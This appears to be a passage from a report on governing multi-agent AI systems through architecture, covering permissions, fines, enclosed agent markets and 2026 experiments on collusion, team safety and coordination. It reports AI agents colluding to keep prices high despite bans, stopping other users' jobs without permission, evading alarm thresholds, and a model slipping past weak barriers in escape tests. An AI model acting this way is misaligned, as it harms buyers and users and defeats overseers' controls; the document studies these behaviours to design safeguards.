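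Some of the missing evidence could come from ordinary statistics. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Labour's share has stayed near 60% for a century, so a lasting fall would suggest that the economy needed people less. Researchers could then compare countries to see whether governments became less responsive to voters where that share fell furthest.

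## What governing architecture means

Researchers reduced some of the harms described so far by changing the models' surroundings without changing the models themselves. Groups of agents completed more jobs when each agent received a different random number, and prices fell when sellers' agents couldn't see a rival's prices. Governing architecture means making such changes deliberately and keeping them in force. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its subject as "action", not "model behavior". In its design, software restricts what an agent may do, whatever the agent's model proposes. Such restrictions matter because, as RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* points out, two systems with similar abilities can carry different risks depending on how people build them and what they connect to.

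### What can be changed besides the model

The most direct change is to the connections between agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a market for agents into sub-markets separated by firewalls. An agent that runs code could then call one that reads data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

Permissions and spending limits restrict what each agent can do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a set of technical rules for agents' purchases, has the user sign a list of constraints before leaving an agent to shop alone. The bicycle firm might allow only brake cables, for at most €20,000. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment details then check the purchase against those constraints. They must do this with ordinary, predictable code, because the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

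*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a spending limit for the whole collection of agents as well as for each agent, because individual limits don't cap the total. Any copy an agent makes of itself would get no more authority than the original.

Speed limits and pauses give people time to react. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that maintain computer systems, in which each agent can make only a limited number of changes in a given period. A circuit breaker stops the agent and calls a human if the agent's repairs to the same object keep failing, or if a change doesn't improve the reading that prompted it.

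Agents are less likely to make the same mistakes if they run on different models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, suggests that firms whose agents vote on an answer should consider using different models for them. It also suggests having each agent give its answer before it sees the others'.

Many of these measures depend on telling agents apart. A limit of one order per agent achieves little if an agent can register under a hundred names. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts identity first among six basic measures because nobody can enforce the other five against an agent they can't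 identify. Activity records then show what each agent did. Under AP2, for example, signed receipts serve as evidence if a customer disputes a purchase.

Assigned roles can restrict an agent or give it a duty. A market could require an agent to register as a data analyst and then give it access only to the tools and data that analysts need. A team can make one agent its safety lead, as Srinivasan and colleagues did in their experiments.

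Finally, sanctions and prices change what an agent gains from an act. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates, making everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. They would charge a fee for each entry, high if 95% of it repeats existing content and low if it is new and verifiable. They concede that some duplication is useful, so the fee would have to suit the database.

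### Preventing an act or punishing it

A ticket barrier keeps people without tickets off a railway platform, while an inspector lets them on and fines the ones she catches. Researchers were applying this distinction to societies of software agents long before language models. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Jones and Sergot with introducing it to the field. "Regimentation" makes an act impossible, while "regulation" leaves agents able to break a rule but tries to prevent it. A bank can regiment its own computers so that no account is overdrawn. But it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so it can only regulate that.

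In *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, Bench-Capon uses an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two machine gunners are holding off an enemy. Each does better by running away, whatever the other does, but if both run, the enemy wins and captures them. The army can chain them to their guns, shoot deserters, or instil enough loyalty that they choose to stay. With AI, instilling loyalty corresponds to changing the model's disposition, while chaining the gunners and shooting deserters correspond to architecture.

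In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre make the distinction exact by drawing an agent's choices as a tree. Regimentation cuts off the branches that lead to a violation. "Perfect enforcement" keeps those branches but changes the payoffs so that the agent can always do better by obeying, though an agent that doesn't act on its payoffs can still break the rule.

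Real enforcement is rarely perfect, because some violations go unnoticed. If an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule and the chance of detection is *q*, a fine *F* deters it only if

*qF* > *g*.

If a supplier's agent gains €1,000 from a violation and gets caught one time in ten, the fine would have to be more than €10,000 to deter it. A smaller fine becomes a price for breaking the rule. Bench-Capon notes that this may suit everyone when a library user pays to keep a book longer, but no payment makes up for a train crash.

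Someone also has to impose the fine. Grossi and colleagues add an enforcer to the tree, but the enforcer can choose whether to punish, so the designer must also ensure that the enforcer follows the rules. *Institutional AI*, whose sanctions target collusion between sellers' agents, uses software to apply published penalties without altering the agents' own decisions.

Prevention avoids the problem of unreliable enforcers, but it can block a lot of harmless activity. Bench-Capon describes two trains that share a narrow tunnel. A train that enters usually meets no other train, but a rule that prevents all crashes must hold one train back whenever the other might be coming. Grossi and colleagues describe a compromise in which an agent may act provisionally and the system reverses the act if the result is unacceptable. This works only for acts that can be undone. The steel mill, for example,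 could accept orders all morning, add them up at noon and cancel the excess before anything leaves the warehouse.

### An enclosed market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these measures in a "virtual agentic sandbox economy", an enclosed market where agents trade services. The enclosure separates the agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. The agents get outside information through approved gateways, and people check their outputs before they affect the real world.

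To enter the market, an agent needs a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. A tamper-resistant ledger records the agent's actions. Before taking on a high-stakes task, the agent deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If transactions suddenly multiply or one group of agents takes over the computing power, the market might first raise fees or slow down particular agents. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity.

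These market rules are one of four layers of protection. Each agent must also meet its own safety standards, including alignment and reliable shutdown. Human and automated overseers monitor the market, and outside it there are laws, insurance and international agreements. The proposal still depends on work to make individual models safe.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of harmful acts, one act in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they all miss the same acts, one in ten does. Correlated failures are a real concern because the design uses AI in several layers. An AI overseer that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may well share their blind spots.

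Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Any opening that lets agents do useful work outside the enclosure can also let harm out. Agents could send human checkers more requests than they can handle. Safe agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones, unless a safety certificate lets them charge more. Anyone who gained control of the market's central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

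Agents might also learn where the alarm thresholds are and stay just below them, so the researchers would keep the thresholds secret. Secrecy makes sense for detection but less for deterrence, since an agent can't avoid a penalty if it doesn't know what triggers it. A market would probably need public rules about conduct and secret methods of checking compliance.

The researchers suggest that such a market might be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because overseers can see transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's reasoning. This is plausible for fraud or runaway spending, but less convincing for sellers that keep prices high without exchanging messages, since the ledger would show only ordinary sales.

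### Governing whole systems

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond the model. Testing before release works best if training largely determines what a model can do, but people can add to its abilities afterwards by giving it more computing time per answer, better tools, or data that its developer never had. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw.

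Goemans and colleagues propose four further targets for governance:

- **Systems:** a company that builds an unusually capable coding agent on someone else's model would test the finished agent.
- **Organisations:** a developer would need internal reporting channels and staff responsible for safety.
- **Agents:** rules would cover what people delegate to agents and how agents deal with one another.
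- **Cloud providers:** the companies that run the models could look for dangerous uses, for instance when suspicious content coincides with a spike in computing.

They doubt that cloud monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve, and reply that additions let more people reach dangerous abilities even if the most capable systems get no better. They want these measures to complement the governance of models.

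This is a good argument for testing finished systems, but most of it concerns what one enhanced system can do, which is behavioural risk. Goemans and colleagues address systemic risk mainly when they discuss widespread deployment, which can spread one model's flaw everywhere or let failures cascade. They suggest multi-agent tests, agent identities and communication rules for those problems, but don't show how well these measures work.

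Whoever introduces such measures also needs authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. A company that runs every agent in a system can rearrange them as it likes. When several companies share a marketplace, its operator can set common rules, which are needed to prevent collusion because the sellers profit from it. On the open internet, nobody can impose rules on everyone, so a company is mostly limited to deciding whom its own agents deal with and how much they may risk.

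### Three senses of "independently of model behaviour"

A claim that an architectural measure works "independently of model behaviour" can mean at least three things. As before, *H*(*d*, *a*) is the expected harm from systems with dispositions *d* in architecture *a*, and *a*′ is the architecture with the measure in place.

- **Same model:** the measure lowers harm while the models stay as they are, so *H*(*d*, *a*′) < *H*(*d*, *a*) for the models in use.
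- **Worst case:** the measure lowers the greatest harm that any dispositions in a range *D* could cause, so max *H*(*d*, *a*′) < max *H*(*d*, *a*), where each maximum is over all *d* in *D*.
- **No knowledge needed:** people can design and enforce the measure without knowing the models' dispositions. This concerns what the designer knows, so *H* alone can't express it.

A worst-case claim depends on which models *D* includes. In the experiment with two servers, different random numbers helped Sol and Gemini but not Haiku, so the worst average shortfall among the three models fell only from 2.88 jobs to 2.00. If *D* also included a model that always waits, the worst shortfall would be all eight jobs, with or without different random numbers.

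A spending limit can meet all three standards. Suppose the bicycle firm's bank refuses any payment that would take the agents' combined spending above €50,000 a day. If the agents sometimes overspend, the limit reduces the loss, and the firm doesn't have to change the model. The limit holds whether the agents make mistakes, copy one another or collude. To set it, the firm needs to know how much it can afford to lose, but not how the agents are likely to behave.

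Even so, the limit doesn't help with every model or every harm. If the agents would never overspend anyway, it achieves nothing, and it may block an urgent €60,000 order that the firm needs. It also doesn't prevent harm that requires little spending, such as an agent emailing the customer list to a rival.

A safety lead that is itself an AI agent meets only the same-model standard. It can reduce harm if its model does the job well. But if *D* includes models that approve everything, the worst case is as bad as it was without a safety lead, and nobody can tell whether appointing one will help without knowing how the model behaves in that role. The lead is an enforcer in Grossi and colleagues' sense, and is just as free to neglect its duty.

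The table sorts the other examples in the same way.

| Measure | Same model | Worst case | No knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between sub-markets | Yes, if agents misuse direct contact | Yes, if it stops the dangerous requests | Yes, if fixed rules decide what passes |
| Daily ceiling on total spending | Yes, if agents overspend | Yes, for money spent | Yes |
| Fixed cap on orders per hour | Yes, if agents order too fast | Yes, for harm that takes many orders | Yes |
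| Agents on different models check one another | Yes, if their errors differ | No, they may share a flaw | No |
| Identity and activity records | Only by supporting other measures | Only by supporting other measures | Yes |
| One agent adds suppliers, another approves payments | Yes, if they don't collude | No, they may collude | Yes |
| AI safety lead | Yes, if it does its job | No | No |
| Fines and fees | Yes, if agents respond to them | No, some agents may ignore them | Partly, since the right amount depends on how agents respond |

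Using a variety of models is a borderline case. A firm that buys a new model changes *d*, so any improvement may come from the new model rather than the variety. The change is purely architectural only if the firm rearranges models it already uses, for example by having each one check another's work instead of its own.

The worst-case entries also assume that agents can't get around the software that enforces the rules. An agent that can break into the bank's payment system isn't bound by its spending limit. AISI's escape tests with Mythos 5.2 showed that a model can sometimes get past weak barriers unnoticed. Designers therefore need to know whether an agent could break out, even if they don't need to know whether it is inclined to.

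## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the model

Four studies published in 2026 tested architectural measures on real models by keeping the models the same, changing their surroundings and comparing the results. Such a comparison can show that a measure works for the models tested, but it can't prove a worst-case claim, which also covers untested models. A single model that the measure fails to restrain is enough to disprove the claim.

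The experiment with two servers only regrouped the same prompts, but most of these changes also gave the agents new instructions, so a model may be responding to the wording rather than to the structure.

### Fining firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* tested sanctions in the game that Lin and colleagues used, where two agents run rival firms and choose how much of each of two products to make. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, three inexpensive models from 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself and against both of the others, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each set of rules, for 90 runs per set.

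In the baseline runs, the agents' only instruction was to maximise long-run profit. In the next 90 runs, their prompts also contained a notice that banned colluding, dividing markets and restricting output, but nobody enforced it. In the last 90, software monitored the market and punished violations.

The monitoring program was ordinary code with fixed thresholds. It searched the public figures for signs of collusion, such as a firm making mostly one product or dominating the sales of one. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round. If the pattern persisted, it could also be barred from the market for several rounds. A firm that competed in both products again for two rounds earned credit towards a smaller fine. A public file listed every possible sanction in advance, and the program could impose no others.

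The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The rating depends on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under ordinary competition. With the costs in Lin and colleagues' main version, a competing firm would put about 64% of its output into its cheaper product, and 84% would count as severe.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
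|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average rating in all six pairings. The written ban cut the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself, but the rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

The fines were large enough to make dividing the market unprofitable if firms paid them often enough. In Lin and colleagues' game, dividing the market completely earns a firm about 356 extra a round. A 35% fine on its profit of 1,800 is 630, which cancels the gain if the firm pays it in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine cancels the gain if the firm pays it in at least one round in five.

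The rating measures how firms divide a market, which is only one way to exploit buyers. If both firms made 30 units of each product, the price would be 70 instead of the competitive 63.3, and each firm would earn 1,500 instead of 1,444, but the run would still get a rating of 0. The monitoring program also flagged rivals whose output stayed too similar, so it might catch these firms, but they could vary their quantities a little to avoid it. Total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, but because the firms were paying fines, this doesn't show how much buyers gained.

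### Penalties and instructions

Agents under the enforced rules also got more information than agents under the written ban. Each round, they received a notice listing their firm's status, the other firm's status and any penalties so far. If their firm was in trouble, they also got advice on how to recover its standing, starting with "Diversify across commodities". A model could follow that advice simply because it was instructed to, without weighing a fine against a profit. The written ban forbade specialising, but the next paragraph instructed the agents to maximise their own firm's profit.

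Separating the two influences would require some runs with the notices but no fines and others with fines but no advice, and *Institutional AI* has neither. Its enforcement records do show that the agents didn't simply obey from the start. The program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in all. Knowing that the market had a regulator was therefore not enough to make most of these firms comply. Their behaviour may have changed because they were fined or because they read the same specific advice round after round.

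*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared warnings with penalties more directly, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the pricing market from Fish and colleagues' experiments. With instructions that stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Reducing each firm's payoff by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and adding a third active seller lowered them most. Garra calls this evidence preliminary. DeepSeek's prices were also much closer to competitive at the outset than GPT-4's were in the original experiments, so there was less collusion to remove.

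In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and almost to cost. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents running on another DeepSeek model, R1, still tended to keep prices high when their prompts told them not to collude. Anyone relying on such an instruction would therefore need to know how their model responds to it.

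The results for the enforced rules support the same-model claim in every pairing, but they don't support the worst-case claim. Only suspension would stop an agent that ignored its fines, and the program suspended firms just 12 times. It turned down 244 other suspension requests because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

The experiment only partly supports the claim that designers need no knowledge of the models. The monitoring program needed only market data, but the researchers chose the fines and credits by trying several versions on one family of models and checking the best on another. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) adds that this experiment, like earlier ones, intervened while collusion was still forming. Intervening might have less effect on firms that have profited from a divided market for years.

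### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Fines are a natural remedy for rivals who profit from doing harm, but they are less useful in a team whose members all want the job done properly and each attend only to their own part. Srinivasan and colleagues studied such teams using the tasks from Shen and colleagues: sepsis triage, news recommendation and ten consulting proposals. They tested five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement in the two software tasks.

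Each software team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each programmer, and the programmers couldn't message one another. In the sepsis task, the finished program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445 a patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or, in the news task, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

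The table shows how many percentage points lower a team scored than a single agent running on the same model, with the most capable model first.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other, so a model's general capability doesn't predict how safe its teams will be. A good result on one task doesn't predict this either. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the sepsis gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a large gap here.

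Several obvious remedies did not consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers had programmers review one another's work, gave each programmer a dedicated reviewer, and had the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety. A group chat recovered 54 of the 59 points that Mythos Preview's teams had lost on sepsis, but did not help Opus 4.6's teams.

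The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, then made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change anyone's code. The next table gives the average gain over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
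|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination more than closed the gap on sepsis and closed about two-thirds of the gap on news. A similar pair of measures, with an independent ethics lead, also worked best for Opus 4.1 in the consulting tasks.

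A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case but cost $4,000 per patient. The researchers therefore aimed to match a single agent's score rather than maximize it. They also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, which gave a fairer comparison for teams whose instructions mentioned safety.

### Diffusion of responsibility

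Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, although any of them would have dealt with it alone. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this effect in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. A programmer in one of these teams might notice that the finished program was sending sepsis patients home, but regard this as outside its assignment. Keeping to an assignment is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also cause harm, but it causes problems when nobody's assignment includes the final result.

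To measure this, the researchers had another model read each run's transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen it endanger patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to quote evidence for every "yes". Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than single agents.

The researchers then checked whether these behaviours could account for the gap. A regression that predicted the safety score from the arrangement and the model put a single agent 24.1 points ahead of a team. The lead fell to 18.4 points when they added whether anyone had tested the program, to 16.8 when they also added discovery of the harm, and to 3.9 when they also added an attempt at a fix. Teams and single agents that did the same amount of checking and fixing therefore got similar scores, and the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

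The safety specification seems to work differently. Its benefit fell only from 15.2 to 14.4 points when the researchers accounted for the three behaviours. They infer that the specification made programmers more cautious in their own parts without making them check the whole.

Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of the news results, where the same calculation reduced a single agent's lead only from 12.4 points to 10.4. Even the 84% for sepsis doesn't prove cause and effect. The researchers chose which runs used a team but not which agents tested the program, so something else about a run could have led to both more testing and a better score.

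The lead gained a duty but no new tools, so these results support only the same-model claim. On sepsis, a safety lead alone added 79 points for Mythos Preview but nothing for Opus 4.1, whose teams had little room to improve. All five models come from Anthropic, so a company using another developer's model would have to test whether a safety lead helps.

### The order in which agents speak

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues changed only which of four agents spoke first. The agents all ran on the same model and acted as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. They assessed 5,760 fictional loan applications, which covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Each agent read what the earlier ones had written, and the last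 one made the decision. Four agents can speak in 24 different orders.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 points |

These figures come from a summary in the paper's appendix. The main text gives the small model's approval rate as 67% to above 95% and the larger models' span as 14 points, but a few lines later it gives spans of 59 points for the small model and more than 21 for the larger ones. A caption in the appendix puts the small model's maximum at 97.8%. The appendix is the better source because it covers every order tested, and the discrepancies don't change the conclusion. With 5,760 applications, random variation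 in a model's answers would typically move an approval rate by less than one point.

Committees approved the fewest loans when the risk manager spoke first, and the most when the data scientist or the consumer advocate did. When an earlier agent hedged, for instance by calling a risk slightly elevated but acceptable, risk managers who spoke later took this as a warning, and refusals were 23% higher than when the same data was worded neutrally.

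In a second arrangement, the four agents assessed each application separately, and a fifth agent acted as judge and combined their recommendations. This removes the effect of speaking order for any model, because an agent can't be swayed by opinions it never sees. The arrangement therefore meets the worst-case standard for that one problem, and it requires no knowledge of the models.

However, it created a different problem for the small model, which now approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores, making the committee of little use to a lender. The 70-billion-parameter model approved 81.7%, ranging from 75% of applicants with low scores to 90% of those with high scores.

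The paper's full title says that safety and fairness depend on topology, "not on model scale or alignment", but its results contradict the part about scale. The larger Llama model was about a third as sensitive to speaking order, judging by the standard deviation, and it could still tell good applicants from bad ones when the agents voted separately. The right arrangement of agents therefore depends on the model.

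However, the larger models were worse at correcting errors made earlier in the discussion. Their agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of these errors, whereas the small model's agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20%. A committee of four large-model agents therefore added little to the first agent's opinion.

The study is strong evidence that rearranging the same agents can change what they decide. It is weaker evidence about how to make them safe, because an approval rate of 36% isn't obviously more or less harmful than one of 95%. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

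### One agent for everyone or one each

The loan committee worked for one lender, but agents that interact often have different users, who want different things from the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared having one agent, the coordinator, handle every user's requests with giving each user a separate agent. The separate agents could message one another in only some of the runs. The study covers 77 scenarios and five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement in each scenario.

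In one scenario, four researchers' jobs on a shared computing cluster would use 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process) overnight, but their budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for a launch review on Monday, while another says Friday would be fine. All the jobs start automatically, so unless somebody cuts the less important ones early, the budget runs out with much of the work unfinished.

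The other settings were similar. Developers competed for testing time before a software release, urgent patients needed same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The table gives results for the two Anthropic models when the separate agents could communicate. The figures for the cluster and the release are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

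| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. On the cluster, separate agents that couldn't communicate reached 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

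More communication didn't always help, though. In the clinic, where agents could see one another's patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better without messages than with them (81% against 70%). When patients gave all their information in a single call, separate agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well as the coordinator (93% against 97%).

In larger groups on the cluster, a larger share of agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't test for that directly. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents instead interfered with other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without permission between four and seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a high total score can include treatment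 that a user would resent.

The two arrangements differ in more than the number of agents. The coordinator had every user's request from the start, while each separate agent initially knew only its own user's. A coordinator also has no conflict of loyalty. The study therefore shows what people can expect from each arrangement, but not how much of the gap between them comes from missing information and how much from divided loyalties.

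A coordinator is also not always available or desirable. The bicycle makers would be unlikely to let one agent place all their steel orders. If one agent set prices for every petrol station in a town, the stations would profit at their customers' expense.

### Making separate agents work better

When people can't use a coordinator, they can still change the rules under which separate agents interact. On the cluster, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the result, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight did even better than the coordinator. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone".

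Adding a lead can also make results worse. In the hardest software release scenario, a lead without guidance cut the result from 65% of the best value to 38% for Opus 5, and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. When the researchers removed the lead and told every agent which fixes mattered most, Opus 5's result rose to 97%, but Sonnet 5's reached only 67%. Also telling the agents that the last fix on the list had to stand down raised Sonnet 5's result to 95% but lowered Opus 5's to 83%. Each variant had only four or five runs in this scenario, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, they suggest that the best instructions depend on the model, which makes it hard to write rules without knowing which models will follow them.

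In the clinic, instructions alone raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, in both cases above the rate with the coordinator. Researchers told the agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information even when it came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. The agents had no reason to resist these instructions, unlike the firms that profited from ignoring a ban on collusion.

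Written rules against overriding others and checking out early helped with the group orders, but the agents still did much worse than the coordinator. The main problem was that an agent often paid for the order before reading a message with another user's request. The researchers changed the ordering software so that an agent could not check out while it had unread messages.

They tested this by rerunning failed episodes. Some would succeed the second time by luck, so they also reran them unchanged. In the unchanged reruns, the request was honoured in 46% of cases for Opus 5 and 30% for Sonnet 5. Letting only a designated lead check out made almost no difference. With the software block, the figures rose to 73% and 62%.

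Of the changes in these four studies, this block depends least on the model. It works the same way for any agent that can't get around the software, and its designers only had to know that messages were arriving too late. But it guarantees only that the agent receives the messages before paying. The agent can still ignore them, and more than a quarter of Opus 5's reruns failed with the block in place.

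## The case for governing architecture, premise by premise

The experiments so far suggest that rearranging agents can make a group safer. The case for governing architecture needs more than that. It has four premises:

1. Some serious harms depend on the architecture in which AI systems operate.
2. Changing the architecture reduces those harms even if the models stay the same.
3. The reduction lasts when the models change or adapt.
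4. The risk doesn't simply move elsewhere.

If all four are true, governing architecture lowers systemic risk overall, although another remedy might lower it further.

The first two premises have good support for small harms. In the experiment with two servers, assigning agents to servers could recover jobs that would be lost even if the agents had ideal dispositions. Some measures also worked without new instructions, such as regrouping the same prompts or blocking payment while messages were unread. The evidence is weaker for serious harms, because no experiment involved a loss that people couldn't reverse. That part of the case rests on theory and the history of banking crises.

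### Why a measured gain may not last

These experiments tested models under a new rule that nobody had trained them for. In a real market, owners would have months to rewrite their agents' instructions or switch to models that earn more under the rule. Developers could also train new models for the rule.

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Past data seemed to show that higher inflation came with higher output, and some economists concluded that a government could buy permanently higher output by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that the relationship came from surprise. When all prices rise unexpectedly, firms partly mistake the rise for extra demand for their own product, so they produce more. In a simplified version of Lucas's model,

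output above trend = *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above its trend. If the government then makes 4% its permanent policy, people come to expect 4% and output returns to its trend, but the higher inflation remains. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when people expected 2%.

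Lucas's general point, now called the Lucas critique, is that people choose their behaviour to suit their circumstances. A new policy changes those circumstances, so estimates of behaviour under the old policy may not hold under the new one. For AI, this means that the dispositions *d* found in a market may themselves depend on the architecture *a*. An experiment with fixed models measures

*H*(*d*, *a*) − *H*(*d*, *a*′),

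but the lasting gain is

*H*(*d*, *a*) − *H*(*d*′, *a*′),

where *d*′ describes the models in use after owners and developers have adjusted to the new rules. An agent that behaves better after a fine hasn't changed its disposition, so an experiment with fixed models can capture that response. It misses the owner who replaces the agent.

Suppose a rule cuts the harm from 95% of firms by 80% but has no effect on the other 5%, which use a model that doesn't respond to it. Harm falls by 76% at first. If the unaffected firms earn more, others will switch to their model. If the ratio of unaffected to affected firms doubles every quarter, the unaffected firms make up 46% of the market after one year and 93% after two. The reduction in harm shrinks to 43% and then to about 6%, even though the rule is still in force and no developer has retrained a model.

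Adaptation can also make a rule work better, for instance if large and reliable fines lead owners to look for models that comply. Lucas's critique therefore implies that evidence from before a rule is a poor guide to its long-term effects, not that the rule will fail. Lucas thought the problem seldom mattered for short-term forecasts, so experiments with fixed models may still be a reasonable guide to a rule's first few weeks.

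Lucas also thought that people's responses become predictable only when they understand a policy and expect it to continue. Researchers could apply this by announcing a rule, letting owners adjust or replace their agents, and only then measuring the harm. None of the four experimental studies in the last section did this. It would be harder with the secret alarm thresholds that Tomašev and colleagues propose, because owners can't adjust openly to a rule they haven't seen.

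### Which measures survive more capable agents

A measure is more likely to last if it doesn't depend on what the agents choose to do. The table gives a rough assessment of several measures.

| Measure | What the gain depends on | Likely effect of more capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on spending | Payment software that agents can't alter | Lasts as long as the software is secure |
| Removing a permission | Software that enforces the removal | Lasts, though agents may gain other dangerous abilities |
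| Delay before an act takes effect | Someone noticing the problem in time | Lasts only if reviewers keep up |
| Fines | Detecting violations, and owners or agents caring about money | Weakens if violations get harder to detect |
| AI safety lead | The lead's skill and willingness to act | Could go either way |

Measures such as fines can weaken quickly as agents become more capable. The fine of just over €10,000 in the earlier example assumed that a supplier's agent gets caught one time in ten. If more capable agents get caught only one time in a hundred, the fine has to exceed €100,000, which may be more than a small firm can pay. More capable monitors could restore the old detection rate, but then the rule's effect depends on whether monitors or agents improve faster.

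A measure can also stop reducing harm because the harm no longer occurs without it, so a fading effect is worrying only if the harm returns. For example, if future agents divide jobs between servers sensibly without help, putting random numbers in their prompts will add nothing.

### Harm that nobody can undo

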